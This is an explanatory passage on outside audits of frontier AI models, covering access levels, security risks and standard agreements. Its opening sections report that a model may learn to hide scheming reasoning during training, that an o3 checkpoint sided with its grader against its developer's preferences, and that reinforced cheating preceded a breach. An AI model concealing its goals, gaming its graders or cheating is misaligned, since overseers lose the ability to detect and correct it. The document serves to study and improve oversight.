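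Apollo worries that a model could start scheming during training and learn to hide it before release. Suppose engineers notice alarming reasoning in a model and train it on more acceptable examples. The reasoning may disappear because the model's goals have changed, or because it has learned not to write them down. A test of the finished model might not show which happened, but a record of what the engineers saw and did could help.

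The evidence for this is only suggestive so far. Apollo tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with its grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Such behaviour can therefore change a lot during training. But it became more common, so a test of the late version would have found it. The experiment doesn't show a model hiding the behaviour before release.

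The Hugging Face breach gives a more practical reason to look at training. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. The three outside investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training because their agreement with OpenAI excluded it, so the public has only OpenAI's account.

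Companies object that access on this scale invites theft. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) identify seven categories of danger in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Outsiders could steal the model, reconstruct its capabilities, tamper with it or find ways around its safeguards. They could also expose secrets by accident, have their passwords stolen, or keep their access after the audit ends. The framework rates these dangers for six kinds of access, ranging from asking the model ordinary questions to accessing the company's computing infrastructure.

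The ratings are informed judgements about what could happen rather than counts of what auditors have done. They come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and Google supported the project. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, but say an evaluator working for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A company would also need staff to supervise visiting evaluators, and a long evaluation could delay a release.

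In reply to the last point, Apollo says auditors could examine a training run while it is under way, without delaying the release. It also proposes keeping sensitive material on the developer's machines and limiting how much can leave. Apollo hopes to carry out these assessments itself, so it is not a neutral judge of how much they are needed.

Most of the security measures that Hurel and colleagues recommend are ordinary, such as giving each evaluator only the access the task requires and ending it on a fixed date. With such measures available, the risk of theft is a good reason to control access but a weak reason to refuse it. Time is often scarcer than access. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

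Charnock and colleagues propose giving auditors more access the more a model has changed. Seeing only the model's answers might be enough for a minor update, while a model with much greater abilities would justify access to its internals and detailed information about its training. This is sensible, but somebody has to judge how much the model has changed before the audit begins. If the company makes that judgement alone, it also decides how closely the auditor can look. Instead, the same short test could be used to measure the change in every release.

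Some of the methods for hidden test data could also give auditors deeper access. *Auditor in a box*, a post on an online forum, proposes running an open-source language model inside an enclave to repeatedly check a company's internal practices. The auditor could verify which model did the checking without reading the company's files. The auditor would still need to know how often the model misses problems, and could measure this by planting a few.

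### Agreements that take months

The parties have to put all these decisions in writing, and hospitals' data agreements alone can take several months. Public permits may not be much faster. Under the European Health Data Space, the body that issues them normally has three months to decide on a complete application, and the data holder then needs time to supply the records.

Standard terms can save much of this work. Five model owners negotiating separately with 32 hospitals need 160 agreements, but 37 signatures are enough if every owner and hospital accepts the same terms. Charnock and colleagues expect emerging standards such as AEF-1 to similarly shorten negotiations over evaluations of frontier models, and suggest that each company appoint one person to coordinate with the evaluators.

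MLCommons tried to automate part of the agreement in the smart-contract trial described earlier, which it ran with Intel and the University of Notre Dame. MedPerf normally builds the rules for using a dataset into the benchmark's workflow, which leaves a hospital little room to set its own. The trial let the data holder attach its own rules to its dataset.

For example, a hospital could allow any model from an approved list to run once before the end of June, and release only averages over at least 50 patients. Software can check each of these conditions in seconds. The trial showed that the mechanism works, but MLCommons gives no figures for the time it saved. A hospital's lawyers would still have to agree to the rules beforehand.

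Other terms are harder to automate. A program can count patients and check dates, but it can't determine whether a study has a legitimate purpose, who should compensate a patient after a leak, or whether a company's objection to a report is reasonable. A contract can at least name who will decide these questions.
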